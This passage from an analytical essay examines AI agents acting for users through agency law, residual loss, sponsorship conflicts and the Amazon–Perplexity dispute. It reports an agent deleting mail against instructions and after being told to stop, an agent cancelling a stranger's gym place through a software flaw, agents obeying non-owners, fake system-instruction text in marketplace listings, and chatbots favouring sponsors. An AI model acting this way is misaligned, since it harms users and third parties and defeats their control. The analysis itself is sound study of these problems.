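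The booking software checked whether someone had permission to make a reservation or join a waiting list. It apparently made no such check when someone cancelled.

| | Inbox | Gym waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asked | Suggestions for archiving and deleting, with no action before her approval | Places in popular classes, then whether he could move up the list |
| What the software allowed | Deleting mail without approval | Booking early and cancelling another member's place |
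| What the agent did | Deleted messages in bulk and continued after she told it to stop | Booked early, then removed the person in first place |
| When the user could have stepped in | Beforehand, by limiting its access; once it had started, only at the computer | After it reported the early bookings, but not between his question and the cancellation |

The evidence for the gym incident is weaker than for the inbox incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates it to 30 April 2026 and relies on Bird's own post and ABC's report. ABC named neither the gym nor the software company, which told ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters. Information Age notes that many readers were sceptical because Bird's employer sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, published advice about the incident, but it too cites ABC's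 report.

If the account is accurate, Bird never asked the agent to remove anyone. He asked whether something was possible, and a human assistant could have replied, "Only if three people drop out." Even a direct request to move him up would not have told the agent how to do it. The agent could have watched for cancellations or written to the gym to ask about another class. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) raises the same problem with a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, and asks whether the agent may use any website it likes or whether the instruction has unstated limits.

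Yue had reserved the decision to delete for herself, but the agent made it anyway. Bird's instructions didn't cover cancelling a stranger's place, so that decision fell under what Grossman and Hart call residual control. But it wasn't Bird's to make or delegate, because the place belonged to another member. A study that counted only decisions taken from users would miss that member's loss.

A rule that the agent may change only the user's own bookings would have covered the case even if nobody had foreseen it. An approval prompt might have helped less, because it could have shown a reservation number without showing whose place it was. The Indian Express cites a Wharton guide to adopting AI agents that lists editing, pausing, stopping and reversing an agent's actions as ways to stay in control. Yue couldn't stop her agent in time, and Bird couldn't reverse what his agent had done.

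### Consent, control and authority

In the United States, the law of agency comes mainly from court decisions. The American Law Institute summarised it in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Courts and legislatures widely treat the Restatement as authoritative, according to *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* by Cheong, Hua and colleagues. Under the Restatement, an agency relationship arises when one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other agrees to do so.

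Both users consented to having the software act for them by setting it up and giving it a task, but they did not consent to everything it did. Yue had expressly withheld consent to any deletion she had not approved. Bird had neither given nor withheld consent to the cancellation, because the possibility hadn't come up. In both cases the agent's side of the agreement is missing, since software cannot agree to anything in the legal sense.

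Both users also kept a right of control, which legally depends on whether the principal may give the agent instructions, not on whether the agent obeys them. A principal can revoke the agent's authority, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. A human assistant who read Yue's message at 6:02 and kept working in her inbox would have been acting without authority. It isn't obvious what counts as notice to software. The message may have reached the program without the language model processing it, or the model may have processed it and carried on.

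An agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what she has said and done. That authority includes the ordinary steps needed for the task. Yue's agent had no actual authority to delete, and a human assistant would not gain it by forgetting her instruction.

Bird's agent had actual authority to book classes. It is less clear whether this covered exploiting a flaw to book them early. If a human assistant reported such a trick and his employer made another request without objecting, he might reasonably think the employer didn't mind. It is much harder to argue that he could reasonably believe he should remove a stranger from the list. Cancelling other people's places is different from hoping they drop out, even though nobody reaches the top of a list unless the people above him move.

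Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal has said or done. It can bind a principal to an act she has forbidden. Suppose Yue had let the agent answer invitations from her address for months, then privately told it to stop, and the agent then accepted another. The organiser might be entitled to treat her as having accepted. No outsider relied on the agent's word in the deletions, so apparent authority hardly matters there.

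At the gym, the software company could reasonably treat bookings from Bird's account as his. The cancellation is different, because the place belonged to someone who had never suggested that Bird's agent could act for them. The software accepted the request because it lacked a check, not because the company reasonably believed the agent had permission.

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act, which means adopting it afterwards with knowledge of the facts. Bird did roughly the opposite when he tried to reverse the cancellation. He then had the agent draft an email telling the software provider about the flaw, and approved the email before it went out.

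### Remedies designed for people

Kolt argues that the conventional solutions to agency problems (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work for AI agents, because the agents' decisions are hard to interpret and they act at unprecedented speed and scale.

Incentives are the clearest case, since software has nothing to gain or lose. Yue's agent wrote that it had violated her rule and added, "It won't happen again." But unless the software stores the rule where it won't be lost, the agent can violate it again when it works through another large inbox.

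The two incidents also show the limits of monitoring. Yue was watching, understood what was going wrong and objected, yet the deletions continued. Bird's agent reported to him promptly and with apparent candor, but only after it had done something it couldn't undo. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, both users incurred some monitoring costs and still had a residual loss, or caused someone else a loss.

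Enforcement usually means making the agent compensate the people he has harmed, which is impossible when the agent owns nothing.

Kolt's argument is stronger against remedies that rely on the agent fearing consequences or a person reacting in time than against limits set in advance. Read-only access to the inbox, or a permission check on cancellations, would have prevented the harm no matter how fast the agent worked or how obscure its reasoning was. Incentives also affect providers, even though they don't affect the software. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies will usually reject behaviour like that in the gym incident. If he is right, such incidents should become rarer, but many could still happen when millions of people use agents.

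### Whether software can be an agent in law

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that AI agents are fundamentally software and that applying agency law to them directly is not the best way to manage them. They instead use that law to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for technical ways to do both. One is the application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another. A website's API can reject a request regardless of what the agent is trying to do. They also want developers to train agents in duties such as loyalty, and to have agents explain their actions so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

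The gym incident supports their view, because a permission check in the API would have stopped the cancellation. It also exposes a weakness in that view, which relies on every website an agent visits having such a check. Users cannot add a missing check, and they cannot easily find out that it is missing. People could exploit the same flaw by hand, but few would have looked for it while booking a class.

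Cheong and colleagues also conclude that AI agents are not agents in the legal sense, but their reasons lead them to a different remedy. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas an AI agent's behaviour depends on the user, the company that trained the model, the company that runs it and the developer of the surrounding software. The user has no contract with most of these parties. In Yue's case, if her explanation is right, the instruction disappeared in a step that neither she nor the agent's model initiated.

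They add that software cannot meet the four main duties of a legal agent: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Yue's agent failed at obedience. Bird's agent did better at disclosure because it told him what it had done, but a careful agent would not have tested the flaw on a real person's reservation. Divided loyalty, where an agent also serves its provider or an outsider, needs separate evidence.

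Control is also less secure than the legal model assumes because agents can obey people other than their owners. Cheong and colleagues cite work by Shapira and colleagues (2026), in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after a non-owner called the request urgent. In another case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before obeying a stranger, then obeyed the stranger without doing so.

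Courts already decide who is responsible when control is divided among a company's many employees and contractors. The claimant can sue the company, which can pay, so she doesn't need to know which employee made the mistake. With an AI agent, however, she may have to show whether the fault lay in the model, the surrounding software or the user's instructions, and Cheong and colleagues point out that few of those involved leave traceable evidence.

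### Who bears the loss

None of these authors judges the two incidents. The table shows what their views seem to imply about them, starting with what would follow if the software were a human agent.

| View | Yue's lost mail | The gym member's lost place |
|---|---|---|
| Software treated as a human agent | The agent owes her compensation but has no money, so she bears the loss | The agent is liable but can't pay; the user may share liability, especially if the act was within the agent's authority or he ratified it |
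| Software treated as a tool, as Desai and Riedl's approach suggests | Yue, unless she has a claim against a supplier | The user of the tool, the company that left out the check, or both |
| Responsibility spread across the supply chain, as Cheong and colleagues propose | Shared, depending on whose part of the system failed | Shared among the user, the agent's suppliers and possibly the booking company |

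Kolt makes liability one of three principles for governing AI agents, alongside inclusivity and visibility. That liability has to fall on a person or a company. Holding users liable would encourage them to limit an agent's access, but they often can't see the flaw that causes the harm. Liability could instead fall on the developer, who can fix the software but has little influence over a user who grants the agent full access.

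Desai and Riedl cite a 2024 ruling in which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable because its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

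The ruling fits the view that software is a tool and that whoever deploys it is responsible for what it does. But the case concerned false information rather than an unauthorised act, and decisions by such tribunals don't bind other courts. The chatbot also belonged to the company whose customer it misled. When a consumer's own agent harms a stranger, the deployer could be the consumer, who did not build the software and may not understand it.

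Who bears a loss could therefore depend on who runs the agent. Yue ran OpenClaw on her own computer, and open-source software usually comes without a warranty, so she would probably have had to bear the loss herself. A subscriber whose agent runs on a provider's servers has a contract with a company that can pay, though the terms may limit what the subscriber can recover.

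## Agents whose interests differ from the user's

Before a subscriber can claim compensation for her agent's bad choice, she has to show that it left her worse off. She can easily point to deleted mail, but if the agent books an adequate hotel when a better one was available, she may never find out. Residual loss measures this harm as the value of the choice she would have made knowing all the options and their terms, minus the value of the agent's choice.

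The two choices might differ for at least three reasons. First, the user may have stated her goal incompletely. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experimental marketplace, an agent bought a man the exact snowboard he already owned, probably because nobody had told it he had one. Second, the agent may have acted on information the user would have rejected, such as a restaurant's false claim to be in the Michelin guide. Third, the interest of a provider, advertiser or platform may have shaped the choice. Only the third is a conflict of interest, but all three cause residual loss.

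A researcher can try to separate them by changing one thing and running the agent again.

| Suspected reason | What to change |
|---|---|
| Incomplete goal | Add the missing preference |
| Bad information | Remove or correct the false claim |
| Somebody else's interest | Remove the commission or the sponsor's instruction |

If the agent then picks what the user would have picked, whatever was changed is probably the reason it chose differently before. The user can make the first change herself, but she usually needs the provider's help to make the third.

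### A bike sold for $38 or $65

For Project Deal, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each had a budget of $100. Their agents then traded with one another, and nobody could intervene. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Only one of the all-Opus versions led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

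In one version, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65. In another, a Haiku agent sold the same bike, for the same owner and to the same buyer, for $38. If the owner would have held out for $65 had she known what the buyer would pay, her residual loss with Haiku is $27. If keeping the bike was worth $20 to her, her gain from selling it fell by 60%, from $45 to $18, while the price fell by 42%.

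But perhaps she is a poor haggler and would have got only $50 herself. Compared with that, she lost $12 with Haiku and would have gained $15 with Opus. If selling the bike herself would also have taken an hour, worth $30 to her, she would have been left with only $20, so she was better off with even the weaker agent, which got her $38. A positive residual loss therefore doesn't show that delegating was a mistake.

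The buyer saved the same $27 that the seller lost. Adding the two results together would show no loss from the lower price, so a study has to report the buyer's and seller's results separately.

### Worse deals that people did not notice

The bike was an extreme case. Forty-four items sold in both mixed versions, once by each model, and they fetched $3.64 more on average when Opus was the seller. Across all 782 deals in the four versions, Anthropic estimates that Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable relative to the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The price estimates cover only deals that went through, so Anthropic warns that they could be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

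Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically reliable difference to prices, so users could not easily make up for a weaker model with better instructions.

People rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. They ranked their results from the four versions without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

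With so few people, the true share who would prefer the Opus result could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%, so the evidence that people didn't notice is weaker than the evidence that they got worse prices. The rankings may also reflect something that prices miss. For example, someone who paid $3 more but got the book she wanted may have had good reason to prefer that result.

Haiku got worse prices because it was worse at bargaining, not for any of the three reasons. Its users had given the same interviews, and it had no sponsor. Lack of skill is therefore a fourth source of residual loss, and substituting a more capable model tests for it.

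### A market where researchers know the best choice

Nobody knows exactly what the bike's owner would have accepted. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, avoided this problem by inventing the customers. In their simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each purchase gives a customer

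utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer requires and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items she wants.

Suppose a customer wants tacos and outdoor seating. Tacos cost $20 on average, and a suitable order is worth twice that to her, or $40. The cheapest suitable restaurant charges $17, so her best possible utility is $23. If her agent pays $22 at another suitable restaurant, she loses $5 compared with the best choice. If it pays $15 at a restaurant with no outdoor seating, the order counts as worth nothing, so her utility is −$15 and her loss is $38. This overstates the loss for a customer who would have been fairly happy to eat indoors, so a study of real people would need to give partial credit for orders that meet only some of the customer's requirements.

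When the researchers supplied the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total utility for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and did worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three results to 100 reduced that total by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from.

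Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Taking the first of several equally good offers doesn't harm the customer, so these rates don't directly measure customers' losses. But they do mean that a better offer is unlikely to be chosen if it arrives late.

This bias also makes shadow principals harder to detect, because it skewed the agents' choices towards fast businesses even though nobody had paid for the advantage. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. A skewed pattern of choices is therefore a reason to look for a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

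The researchers also gave some businesses descriptions containing fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text made to look like system instructions. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they did influence GPT-4o and two small open models, which often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when its description included fake instructions.

Newer models may resist such tricks better but have other weaknesses. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models that operate a screen as a person would and found them highly susceptible to nudges, design features that steer people towards a choice. More reasoning changed which nudges worked best but didn't make the agents immune.

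### Two flights, one of them sponsored

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts of interest directly. In one test, a chatbot could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, and its instructions gently suggested favouring the sponsor. According to the marketing blog Goodie, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

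Suppose the fares are $300 and $580 and the flights are otherwise identical. If an agent buys whatever it would have recommended, the user's expected loss is $232 at the 83% rate and $78 at the 28% rate. A user who sees both fares can refuse the expensive one, but not if the agent pays without asking. To find how much of the loss sponsorship causes, a researcher would also need to know how often each model picks the expensive flight when nobody sponsors it.

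Some users may lose more than others. Feedbagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* quotes the researchers' finding that the models' behaviour varied strongly with the user's apparent socio-economic status. Telling a chatbot to advertise may also make its answers slightly worse when there is nothing to sell. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), telling chatbots to include advertisements lowered their scores on some standard tests by roughly 2%.

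A platform can favour a sponsor by choosing which questions to ask the user, without changing how the agent makes its recommendation. Suppose a booking platform earns most from a motorway hotel, the only one with a pool. It asks the user whether she would like a pool but not whether she wants to stay in the old town. She truthfully says yes to the pool, and an agent with no information about commissions picks the motorway hotel. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this tactic with synthetic shoppers, which can show how it works but not how common it is.

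The simple test in the table would fail in this case. If a researcher added the missing preference for the old town, the agent would switch hotels, and the loss would seem to come from an incomplete goal. But the goal was incomplete because of the platform's interest. To detect that, the researcher would have to change which hotel pays the platform and see whether the agent's questions change too.

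### Recommendations that training rules out

A provider's training can also limit what an agent will recommend, even when no advertiser is involved. Park uses the term "behavioural feasible set" for the range of recommendations a model can still give after such training.

Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options, one of which fitted the values that providers train into their models. In one dilemma, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the contamination, or stop production and find the source. The second option fits the trained values. Park put each dilemma to each model 50 times, then repeated it with added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. Park counted a reversal when a model chose the option that fitted those values at least half the time without the added pressure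 but less than half the time with it.

| Model | Dilemmas in which it initially favoured the trained option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

To express how hard a reversal is, Park uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a model initially picks the trained option with probability *p*, moving it to an even split requires a shift of at least

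−½ ln[4*p*(1 − *p*)]

The shift needed to reverse a model's choice is 0.51 when the model's initial probability of making that choice is *p* = 0.9, 1.61 at *p* = 0.99 and 2.76 at *p* = 0.999, so a model that starts out nearly certain has much further to move. Park assumes that training sets a maximum shift for each situation. Nobody outside the company that trained the model can observe this maximum, so Park infers that it is small when a prompt fails to reverse the model's choice. However, Park's prompts were short, and a more detailed one might have succeeded.

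The untrained model's 67% probably overstates its flexibility. It chose the trained option 49% of the time overall, about the rate expected from choosing at random. Park counted only the dilemmas in which the model initially chose that option at least half the time, and a model choosing at random would fall below half on many of the repeats. The low rates for the trained models don't have this problem.

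If the agent won't support the option a user would choose when informed, she can't get the agent to recommend it by rewording her request. Her residual loss is at least the difference in value to her between that option and the best one the agent will support. Another provider's agent might give her a different answer. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, pressure reversed GPT-5 mini's recommendation in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 11%. Neither model reversed its recommendation in dilemmas about physical safety or honesty.

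Not every such loss is bad. A factory owner who can't get an agent to support continued production may lose money, but people who eat the factory's food may be safer. The trained model isn't neutral, either. When Park asked Llama to rank five groups by priority, it put shareholders first in 69% of answers before alignment training and 28% after, while customers rose from 8% to 42%. The rankings after training were almost as uneven but favoured different groups. Park thinks providers restrict their models partly to protect themselves from liability and reputational damage, which is an interest of their own even where the public shares it.

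### Which of the user's preferences counts

Even when researchers can ask a user what she would have chosen for herself, she may answer differently on different days. In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, Schrage describes a chief financial officer who clears 17 of an agent's recommendations after midnight. He asks whether the person in charge is the one who set the quarter's priorities or the tired one who wants to go to bed. Schrage builds on the economist Thomas Schelling, who treated a person's present and future selves as players with different preferences in a game. An agent that obeys every instruction can still act on preferences the user had when she wrote the latest prompt that conflict with her preferences at other times.

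Suppose a user tells her agent on Sunday to spend no more than $120 a night on a hotel. On Thursday, after a bad day at work, she tells it to book a $180 suite instead of a $100 room. She values the room at $125 on both days, but the suite at $130 on Sunday and $215 on Thursday.

| | Loss by Sunday's values | Loss by Thursday's values |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books the suite | $75 | $0 |
| The agent books the room | $0 | $10 |

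Neither column is obviously right. She may have thought more carefully when she made the plan on Sunday, but by Thursday she knew how much she needed a rest. A researcher could ask her again a month after the trip and report the whole range of answers.

Schrage proposes recording what a person committed to, what the agent proposed and what happened, and measuring the gaps between them. If the finance chief revises one of the 17 recommendations and accepts the rest, the deference rate is 94%. Commitment drift is the gap between the original plan and the outcome. Like a high approval rate, a high deference rate could reflect justified trust or fatigue, so Schrage treats these figures as evidence rather than a diagnosis.

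He also proposes an "agent charter", a set of standing instructions under which the latest request does not automatically override earlier commitments. In his example, a finance chief tells an agent to flag any supplier renewal above a 5% threshold, then at 11 pm tells it to push one through. The agent logs the conflict and raises it instead of obeying or refusing. For important decisions, the user would have to state what had changed since the original commitment instead of just clicking "confirm".

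Schrage offers no data on whether this improves decisions. He says no self has the final word, but his procedure still favours the self that wrote the charter in a calm moment. He accepts that many people won't want such measurement, and that constant deliberation could itself erode their agency. He would therefore reserve the measurement for consequential decisions, so most hotel bookings would probably be excluded.

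### Labels, duties and a choice of agents

Companies have gone further in adopting disclosure than any other remedy. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed official documentation in May 2026 and found that AI assistants mostly put advertisements in clearly labelled units. In ChatGPT, for example, they could appear below responses for some users of the Free and Go plans. Such labels help a user who reads the answer, but they help much less when an agent buys the product while the user is asleep. A label on a hotel also wouldn't reveal that the platform had chosen its questions to favour that hotel.

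Stocker and Lehr also consider transparency only part of the solution. They point out that the better an agent serves its user, the more she will trust it, and the more exposed she will be if it stops serving her.

Users can partly counter sponsored recommendations themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four sponsorship experiments on 12 models and found that adding a prompt of about 30 tokens (roughly 20 words) removed the effect of sponsorship on every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. The paper argues that educating users doesn't solve the problem of harmful products. The prompt is easy to add, but only people who suspect a problem will use it. A provider could build it in for everyone, though one that earns commission has little incentive to.

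A legal duty of loyalty would put the burden on the company. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users such a duty, and that a conflict of interest breaches it even if no harm results. Users could therefore prove a breach without showing which choice would have been best for them, although they would probably still need to show this to claim damages. The paper is about assistants that keep people engaged, but its reasoning could extend to shopping agents. The paper also argues that correcting an agent's behaviour isn't enough if the developer still has the same conflict of interest, and recommends independent review of training.

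Loyalty wouldn't have helped the people whose agents used Haiku or the customers whose agents took the first offer, because those agents weren't serving anyone else. A duty of care or a better model would be more relevant in these cases.

Users could also switch to a better agent. The range from 28% to 83% in the sponsored-flight test suggests the choice matters a lot. But competition works only if people can tell good agents from bad ones, and the participants in Project Deal gave little sign that they could. Published test results would be a better guide than users' own satisfaction. Even then, Stocker and Lehr expect that people with more money and skill may end up with the better agents.

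Regulators could require such tests. A useful rule would make providers run the same requests with and without a sponsor's payment, and compare the questions the agent asks and what it buys. Suppose the payment raises purchases of the sponsored product from 20% to 30% of requests, and each extra purchase leaves the user $15 worse off. The average loss is $1.50 per request, which hardly any user would notice, but over a million requests it comes to $1.5 million. The US Federal Trade Commission hosts the researchers' slides about *Ads That Talk Back* on its website, but they don't set out the agency's position on agents that buy things for consumers.

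## Amazon, Perplexity and the right to send an agent into one's account

An agent can't help its user buy from a shop that blocks it, even if the agent is loyal, competent and fully under the user's control. Since November 2025, Amazon and the AI startup Perplexity have been arguing in court about whether a shop may block an agent sent by its own customer.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer. It has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Judge Smith (2026), writing for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

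Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that his company's AI products weren't allowed in its store, and told Perplexity again afterwards. The dispute centers on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser uses to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use one that would have revealed the Assistant and allowed Amazon to block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity also deliberately changed the string after Amazon blocked the Assistant.

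Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its AI tool Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

### Whose permission counts

Amazon argued that a customer's consent isn't enough to let another company into Amazon's computers. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney largely agreed. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains one side until the case is decided. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, she relied on a decade-old case in which a company called Power Ventures had sent messages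 through Facebook with users' consent. The appeals court held Power Ventures liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

Chesney's order never took effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

Perplexity argued that its users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout without anyone thinking Apple has accessed the store's servers. Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, whereas the Assistant navigates the site on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Konnath (2026), in *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, quotes Amazon as calling Comet "a textbook violation" of the law.

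On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. Smith reasoned that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the user accesses Amazon with its help. Perplexity's servers communicate with the user's browser but never directly with Amazon's servers. The court also resolved any ambiguity in Perplexity's favour because the statute is mainly criminal, and it worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary Comet users criminals.

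The court didn't decide whose permission counts, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. Smith adds that the result might be different if Perplexity controlled the Assistant more closely, and that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The reasoning also depends on where the software runs. If the same agent ran in a browser on Perplexity's servers, those servers would contact Amazon directly and Perplexity might lose, even though the user would have just as much control over the agent.

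Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place in September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge dismissed some of the amended claims but let those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

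### The platform's case and the user's case

Amazon can reasonably argue that it should know who or what is using an account. Fraud teams look for behaviour that doesn't match the customer's, so an agent can trigger false alarms or make real fraud harder to spot. Agents can also overload a site or expose other people's data. If an agent follows malicious instructions and buys 40 phones, Amazon may have to deal with the returns even though it had no part in choosing the agent.

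In September 2026, Amazon also blocked Muse, an agent from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, saying those apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

There was little evidence that Comet was dangerous, though. Smith found that only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that example didn't involve Amazon. Perplexity said it had dealt with any such risks and that the expert couldn't fully reproduce them. This doesn't show that Comet is safe, but a platform that wants to exclude an agent on safety grounds should be able to offer more evidence than this.

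The user can argue that the agent does nothing in her account that she could not do by hand, such as searching the shop, comparing prices and buying a kettle. It can save her an hour of reading reviews, and it may be less influenced by advertisements. The food delivery comparison is weaker here, because a delivery app lists the restaurant to the public, whereas her agent uses an account that Amazon has already given her.

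Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. Perplexity says that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon's site, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Perplexity also claims that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools, Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Perplexity has commercial interests too. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* describes a lawsuit in which two Comet users allege that the browser recorded the sites they visited after they had switched tracking off. No court has yet tested that allegation.

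### Full control over an agent that can't get in

Suppose a user's agent runs 20 errands a month, eight of them at one shop. She reads every approval prompt, refuses what she doesn't want and can stop the agent at once. If the shop blocks the agent, she must do those eight errands herself, which takes 80 minutes a month at ten minutes each. An audit of the agent's completed tasks would still show that she has full control, because it would cover only the 12 errands the agent still runs.

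Her control over the agent is unchanged, but the platform still has the right to refuse it. A study of users' authority should therefore also report what share of the tasks users want done the agent can attempt, which is 60% in this case. Researchers can't calculate this share from logs alone, because people stop asking for tasks they know the platform will block. They could ask users in advance what they would like to delegate, then have the agent try each task.

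An agent could also score 100% by passing for a person. Its user would then have real authority over her account without clear formal authority, and might be breaking terms she agreed to. Amazon told people using Muse that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". A customer with a legal right to use an agent has formal authority, but cannot exercise it if the shop blocks the agent. Researchers should therefore record whether the platform knowingly admitted the agent or failed to notice it.

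If platforms can refuse agents, providers have a reason to conceal them, since an honest user-agent string makes an agent easier to block. Users and platforms could both be better off if platforms reliably admitted agents that identified themselves.

### A right with four limits

Yukun Zhang and Kemu Xu propose something similar in *Delegation Rights*. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated proxy use privileges she already has, and limit it in four ways. The right is revocable, so she can end the agent's access at any time. It preserves identity, in that the agent acts as her representative and doesn't become a customer itself. It is limited in scope, so the agent can't do anything in the account that she couldn't do or hasn't authorised. Finally, it concerns only the mode of use, meaning whether she clicks the buttons herself or has software do it.

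A user's right to send an agent into her account gives her no claim on the platform's code, and it gives the agent's provider no independent right to enter the account. Rules that let people export their data don't cover this right, because a shop could give a customer her full order history and still forbid her agent to place the next order.

Zhang and Xu use an incomplete-contracts model like Grossman and Hart's to compare ways of allocating the right. In the model, a user, an agent provider and a platform invest first and bargain over the gains later. The user sets up workflows and spells out her preferences, the provider adapts the agent to the site, and the platform spends on logins, fraud prevention and reliable servers.

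### Dividing $12 among three

The model divides the gains by the Shapley value. Each party's share is the amount it would add to the total by joining the venture, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time.

Suppose the user, the provider and the shop together gain $12 a month if all three cooperate. Without the agent, the user and the shop would together gain $6. Without the user's work on her own setup, the provider and the shop would together gain $3 from an assistant built into the shop's site. Nobody gains anything alone, and the user and the provider gain nothing without the shop because it can refuse agents.

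| Order of arrival | User adds | Provider adds | Shop adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, provider, shop | $0 | $0 | $12 |
| User, shop, provider | $0 | $6 | $6 |
| Provider, user, shop | $0 | $0 | $12 |
| Provider, shop, user | $9 | $0 | $3 |
| Shop, user, provider | $6 | $6 | $0 |
| Shop, provider, user | $9 | $3 | $0 |
| Average | $4.00 | $2.50 | $5.50 |

If the user now gains the right to send her agent in, she and the provider can gain, say, $3 without the shop's cooperation, for example by having the agent work through her ordinary browser. When the shop arrives last, it adds $9 instead of $12. The shares become $4.50 for the user, $3.00 for the provider and $4.50 for the shop. The right moves $1 from the shop to the other two without changing the total.

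### Why platform control discourages investment

That dollar affects what people are willing to spend beforehand. Suppose the provider can adapt its agent to the shop's site, which would raise every gain the provider contributes to by 20%. The three-way total would rise from $12 to $14.40, so the work is worth $2.40. The provider's share would rise by $0.90 under platform control and by $1.00 under user control, where the adaptation also raises what the provider and the user could gain without the shop. If the work costs $0.95, the provider will do it only under user control.

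The general result has the same form. Let *i* be the provider's investment and *v* the value that the user and the provider can create without the platform's cooperation. User control raises the provider's marginal return on investment by

(1/6) ∂*v*/∂*i*

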